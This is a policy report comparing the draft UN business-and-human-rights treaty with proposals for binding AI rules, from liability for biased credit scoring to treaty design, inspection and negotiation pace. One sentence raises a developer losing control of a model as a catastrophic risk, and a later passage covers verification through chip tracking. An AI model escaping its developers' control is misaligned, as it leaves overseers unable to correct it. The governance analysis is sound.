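The draft covers every sector, and its definition of business activities includes those carried out "by electronic means". It therefore covers AI developers, though a case against one would not necessarily succeed.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in one state licenses a credit-scoring model to a lender in another. The model scores some applicants too low, so the lender refuses loans to people who would have repaid them. Both states have ratified the treaty in its 2023 form.

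The applicants would first need to show a human rights abuse, since nobody has a general right to a loan. Random mistakes by the model may give them a consumer complaint but probably no claim under the treaty. If the model marks down women or an ethnic minority, they can point to the right to equal treatment, and the UN convention on discrimination against women mentions bank loans. A British proposal would limit "human rights abuse" to acts by a business that *directly* undermine someone's rights. Under that wording, the developer could argue that the lender made the decision.

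The developer's home state would have to require the developer to carry out due diligence, including on harm linked to business relationships such as a software licence. That should mean checking for bias before and after the sale. But the draft sets no standard for testing a model or for acceptable error rates. The duty to prevent abuse by third parties would probably not apply, because a developer does not normally control, manage or supervise the bank that buys its software.

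Liability is uncertain for the same reason. The applicants could argue that the developer "facilitated" discrimination, but the draft does not settle whether unknowingly selling a faulty model counts as facilitation. The chair's 2025 wording fits this case much better because it covers a company whose conduct combines with someone else's to cause harm. Bias in credit scoring is also a familiar risk, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

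Proving causation would be harder still. A rejected applicant sees the refusal and perhaps a score. To win against the developer, they would have to show that the score caused the refusal and that the fault lay in the model, not in the lender's data or cut-off point. One person's file is unlikely to prove this. A group action could compare thousands of decisions, but even then nobody could observe whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Panama and Mexico would require states only to consider group actions, which would make such a case much weaker.

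The lender has the applications, the scores and the repayment records of the people it accepted, while the developer has the training data, the test results and earlier versions of the model. A court in the lender's state could order the lender to disclose its records, and could use Article 12 to ask for help in obtaining the developer's. An expert might then run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. However, a model can also discriminate through details that stand in for sex, such as occupation.

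The draft does not require a developer to keep old versions or test logs, so some of the evidence may no longer exist. It also does not address trade secrets, which the developer would almost certainly invoke. Reversing the burden of proof would help, because missing records would then hurt the developer's case instead of the applicants'. A proposal by Palestine and Cameroon to give victims access to independent technical advice and impartial evidence would also help. It may be the most useful amendment for people harmed by software, although, as far as the text shows, neither state wrote it with AI in mind.

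The applicants could sue in the state where the harm happened or in the developer's home state. Suing in the home state would avoid having to enforce a foreign judgment. But if that state had not ratified the treaty, it would have no treaty duty to regulate the developer, open its courts or help with evidence.

No state proposed wording specific to AI in the 2023 and 2024 amendments. The chair's 2025 suggestions mention protecting victims from intimidation "online or offline", but this concerns threats against claimants, not harmful technology. Proposals at the later sessions may have gone further. Outside the negotiations, the Business and Human Rights Centre's event *Beyond self-regulation* was about whether a binding treaty could deliver accountability in the tech sector, but its announcement included no proposed treaty wording.

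### An international tribunal

The campaign proposal that Cuba and Palestine backed in October 2026 calls for an international tribunal that would judge transnational companies when national courts fail. Victims would then not depend entirely on the courts of the home or host state. Neither Article 15 nor Article 18 of the 2023 draft provides for such a tribunal.

States would have to change more than those two articles, because a tribunal needs rules that apply to companies and the draft mostly contains rules for states. Negotiators would have to either bring back direct duties on companies or let the tribunal apply national law, which differs from country to country.

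International courts have rarely had power over companies. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals; in 1998 negotiators failed to agree on a French proposal to include companies. In 2014 African leaders adopted a protocol that would let a regional court try companies for serious crimes, but a decade later it still lacked the ratifications to take effect. Such trials are legally possible, though. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, convicted a media company of contempt and fined it.

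Enforcement is the harder objection. The tribunal would have no police or bailiffs, so it would need national courts to seize a company's assets, many of which are in the home states that have been least willing to accept the treaty. Supporters can fairly point to investment arbitration, where companies already win awards against governments and courts in many countries will enforce those awards. States could agree to enforce the tribunal's judgments in the same way, but they agreed to enforce arbitration awards because they wanted foreign investment, and they have no such incentive here.

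Putting the tribunal in the main treaty could give hesitant governments another reason not to join. Article 17 allows separate protocols that bind only the states that join them, so a willing group of states could create the tribunal without delaying the treaty. The tribunal could still reach a foreign company that had assets in one of those states.

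## Binding duties on AI companies: where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who want binding international rules on AI usually have one of two aims. Some want companies and governments to respect people's rights when they use AI, for instance when software helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Others want to prevent a catastrophe, such as someone making a biological weapon with a model's help or a developer losing control of a model. The UN treaty talks are a much better guide to the first kind of duty than to the second.

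### Who is asking for what

The proposal most like the UN treaty is the draft "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights", to which more than 50 experts contributed. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) make the case for it in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a white paper supported by the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University and several other institutions. States would have to ban uses of AI that conflict with human rights law, let people opt out of AI systems and contest their decisions, and hold multinational companies accountable for the harm their AI does anywhere in the world. Because the convention would bind states, companies' duties under it would be indirect.

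The white paper proposes that the Human Rights Council take the lead, with a General Assembly resolution as the first step. As evidence that the Council can unite states, it cites the Guiding Principles and the Council's 2021 recognition of a right to a healthy environment. Neither is binding, and the Council's own attempt at binding rules for companies has gone through twelve sessions. The Council moved faster in 2009, when it set up a group to draft a protocol that lets children complain to a UN committee, and the text was finished two years later. But that protocol only added a complaints procedure to a convention that almost every state had already joined, and no industry stood to lose from it.

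In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas argued for a framework convention on AI. They acknowledged that many such conventions had been ineffective, so they suggested a hybrid with a wide scope and specific, strong obligations on issues where states already agree. They also complained that people who propose new AI institutions often copy existing ones based on a loose analogy. That criticism applies equally to using the UN treaty as a precedent.

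Some of the calls made in 2025 were more concerned with catastrophe. In September, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Such a limit is closer to arms control than to human rights law.

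### The Guiding Principles as an alternative

Governments could also apply the standards they already have instead of adopting a new treaty. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the expert Working Group, explains how. It draws partly on more than 75 written submissions and covers companies and governments that buy and use AI, not those that develop it. It deals mostly with systems built for a specific task.

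Under the Guiding Principles, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model remains responsible for respecting its customers' rights. The experts want buyers to look for possible harm and demand documentation from the developer. They also want buyers to press for changes together, because a single buyer may have little influence over the few large companies that develop AI. Where the risk to people is high, the experts would put the need to explain an algorithm ahead of the developer's trade secrets.

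Many of the experts' recommendations to governments would need binding law. They want states to require human rights due diligence, place the burden of proof on companies and public authorities, and prohibit AI that cannot comply with human rights standards. They also ask governments to agree on international red lines against practices such as mass surveillance and social scoring, but do not explicitly recommend a treaty. A parliament could pass most of these measures without waiting for the United States or China, which is the best argument for national legislation.

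But national and regional laws often protect only people at home. The experts point out that the EU's AI Act bans certain systems but still lets companies export them. This is the old gap between home and host states, and due diligence by buyers in Europe will not close it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty on AI on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

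The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September treats the public and private sectors differently. A state must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

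Three parties had made such declarations by October 2026. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. The expert Working Group told the UN Human Rights Council that states can decide how far the convention's measures apply to these companies, "if at all". That is a little harsh, since a state must still deal with the risks and report on what it has done, though the convention does not specify how much it must do.

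The convention has wide exceptions. States do not have to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law, and it does not cover national defence at all. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption hardly matters for discrimination by a finished product, but it matters much more for a dangerous model that a developer is still building.

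On 23 October 2026 the Council of Europe convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Data Phoenix, *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*). The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties, including three members, have to ratify before the convention takes effect.

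### Whom the duties bind and which states must join

Kriebitz and Corrigan published the comparison with the Guiding Principles, and Villalobos and Maas published the one with framework conventions. The comparison with the treaty talks below is this report's own reasoning from the texts and the negotiating record. It covers five points: who has duties, which states must join, whether the aim is remedy or prevention, how anyone checks compliance, and how long negotiation takes.

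The comparison holds well on who has duties, because nothing about AI makes it easier to bind a company directly. The Munich proposal and the Council of Europe convention both impose duties on companies through states, so they depend on national law, as the UN draft does.

The dispute over scope could be easier to resolve for AI, at least for duties concerning catastrophic risk. A treaty could limit those duties to the few developers able to train the most capable models. Duties to respect human rights cannot be so narrow, because a small lender or a town council can discriminate with software it has bought. A broad treaty on AI and human rights would probably reopen the argument over whether to cover local businesses.

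Getting the necessary states to join would be harder for an AI treaty, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Neither has ratified the Council of Europe convention on AI. The slow negotiations in Geneva suggest that reluctance among important home states can delay a treaty, and an AI treaty would have fewer other home states to rely on.

The concentration could also help. If two governments control access to most of the leading developers, they could settle a great deal between themselves without the agreement of every country in the UN, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons from 1972. States that buy AI also have power. The EU's declaration covers companies that place AI on the European market, so an American developer that wants European customers has to follow the rules there.

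A country can limit the harm from a biased recruitment tool by controlling what is sold in its market, because the tool does its harm where an employer uses it. This works badly for catastrophic risk, because a country that bans a dangerous model is still exposed to a pathogen that someone designs with it abroad, and a developer can use a model internally without selling it to anyone. A rights treaty among willing states would therefore still be worth having, but a catastrophe treaty without the United States or China might achieve very little.

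### Remedy, prevention and inspection

Much of the UN draft is about people who have already suffered harm and want to sue. That suits cases like the credit-scoring example, but people harmed by AI may not know that a machine had any part in the decision. The expert Working Group therefore wants users to be notified before and after an AI system is put into use.

A right to sue would help much less after a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owned and money could not undo the deaths. The duty has to apply earlier, by requiring the developer to test a model and to stop if the results are bad enough. The UN draft requires due diligence but sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The Council of Europe convention comes slightly closer, because states must require testing before first use "where appropriate" and consider whether certain uses need a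 moratorium or ban.

The difference is easy to exaggerate, because liability also prevents harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, and so does its insurer. Nuclear liability treaties from the 1960s require reactor operators to pay for accidents even when they are not at fault, and to carry insurance or other financial cover. But governments also license and inspect reactors to make them safe, and an AI treaty aimed at preventing catastrophe would need something similar.

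The comparison is weakest on inspection. The UN draft relies on government reports and victims' lawsuits. The Council of Europe convention relies on reports to a conference of its member states, the first due within two years of joining. These methods may be adequate for discrimination, which leaves records and complainants. Inspectors checking that nobody has trained a forbidden model would need access to data centres, records of chip sales or the model itself. The UN negotiators have not had to design inspections of this kind.

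In one way, AI companies may be easier to monitor than clothing brands or mining groups. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, while forced labour can go on in any of thousands of small workshops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore provides for tracking the chips. But inspectors cannot tell what a model can do by counting chips, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors see models they use for defence or intelligence. International Atomic Energy Agency inspections are a closer precedent than anything in human rights law, though enriched uranium is easier to recognise than dangerous software.

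### Twelve years against the pace of AI

When the working group first met in July 2015, no company sold a chatbot based on a large language model. By its twelfth session, such models were in everyday use and could do much of a programmer's work. An AI negotiation that took as long might produce rules for products that no longer existed.

The pace of change in AI matters more for some duties than for others. A rule that lenders must not discriminate made sense before AI and will still make sense as models change. A limit on computing power can go out of date quickly, so a treaty that used one would need a way to change it without asking every state to ratify again. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has such a procedure. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list, if necessary by a majority vote that binds them all.

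A framework convention is another answer, because its technical rules can come later. This worked for ozone, where the Montreal Protocol came two years after the first convention. On climate change, states signed a framework convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. Villalobos and Maas's hybrid would put some firm duties into the first text to avoid such a delay. But the hybrid depends on issues where states already agree, and these may not include the limits that might prevent a catastrophe.

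Sceptics can fairly say that national law is quicker and easier to correct, and that a treaty written too early could lock in a mistake. Supporters can answer that if negotiations take a decade, waiting for the technology to settle means having no rules during the years that matter most. The sceptics' case is good for human rights, where national law can do a lot in the meantime, but weaker for catastrophic risk, where one country's law cannot protect its people from what happens elsewhere.

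### Are such treaties always slow?

Three other negotiations offer a rough check on whether the UN treaty's slow progress is typical.

| Negotiation | Timetable | Result | Whom the rules would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Preparatory work from 2019, adopted in 2024 | One ratification by October 2026, not yet in force | States, which choose how to cover most companies |
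| Platform work standard | On the agenda from 2023, final vote planned for June 2026 | Planned as a convention with a recommendation | States, which would regulate platforms |
| Autonomous weapons | Thirteen years of talks | Agreement in November 2026 to draft an instrument of unsettled legal status | States and their armed forces |

The Council of Europe took about five years to produce its AI treaty, and negotiated the text in roughly the last two. That is fast for a treaty, partly because the text leaves states free to decide how to deal with private companies. The negotiators in Geneva could probably have finished long ago if they had given governments the same freedom. Adopted treaties also still need to be ratified, and the Council of Europe's has only one ratification.

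The second case comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. In 2023 its governing body put work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, on the agenda for a new standard. In June 2025 the ILO's annual conference decided that the standard should be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and left the final vote for June 2026. Under the proposals, platforms would have to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work, and important decisions, such as closing a worker's account, would be open to human review.

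If the conference adopted the convention on schedule, the process took a little over three years, but the result of the vote and the final wording on algorithms need confirming before anyone relies on this case. The ILO has advantages that the treaty talks lack. Employers and workers vote alongside governments, and a convention can pass with two-thirds of the votes, so a few unwilling governments cannot block it, though they can decline to ratify it.

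The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone much worse. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision (EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, and Russia called restrictions premature.

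The mandate was still unclear when the conference was due to close on 20 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that states agreed the next morning to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States therefore have a mandate, but they have not agreed that the instrument will be binding. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that the strongest resistance had come from the United States and Russia.

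The Council of Europe convention disproves the claim that such treaties are always slow. But three cases cannot show how likely a new AI treaty is to succeed, or how long it would take. The cases differ in subject, membership and voting rules, so nobody can tell which of these caused the different outcomes. The consensus rule alone may not explain the slow pace of the weapons talks, because states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 under the same convention and the same rule.

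Supporters of a weapons treaty could also leave the consensus forum, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. They negotiated the landmine treaty in about a year, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
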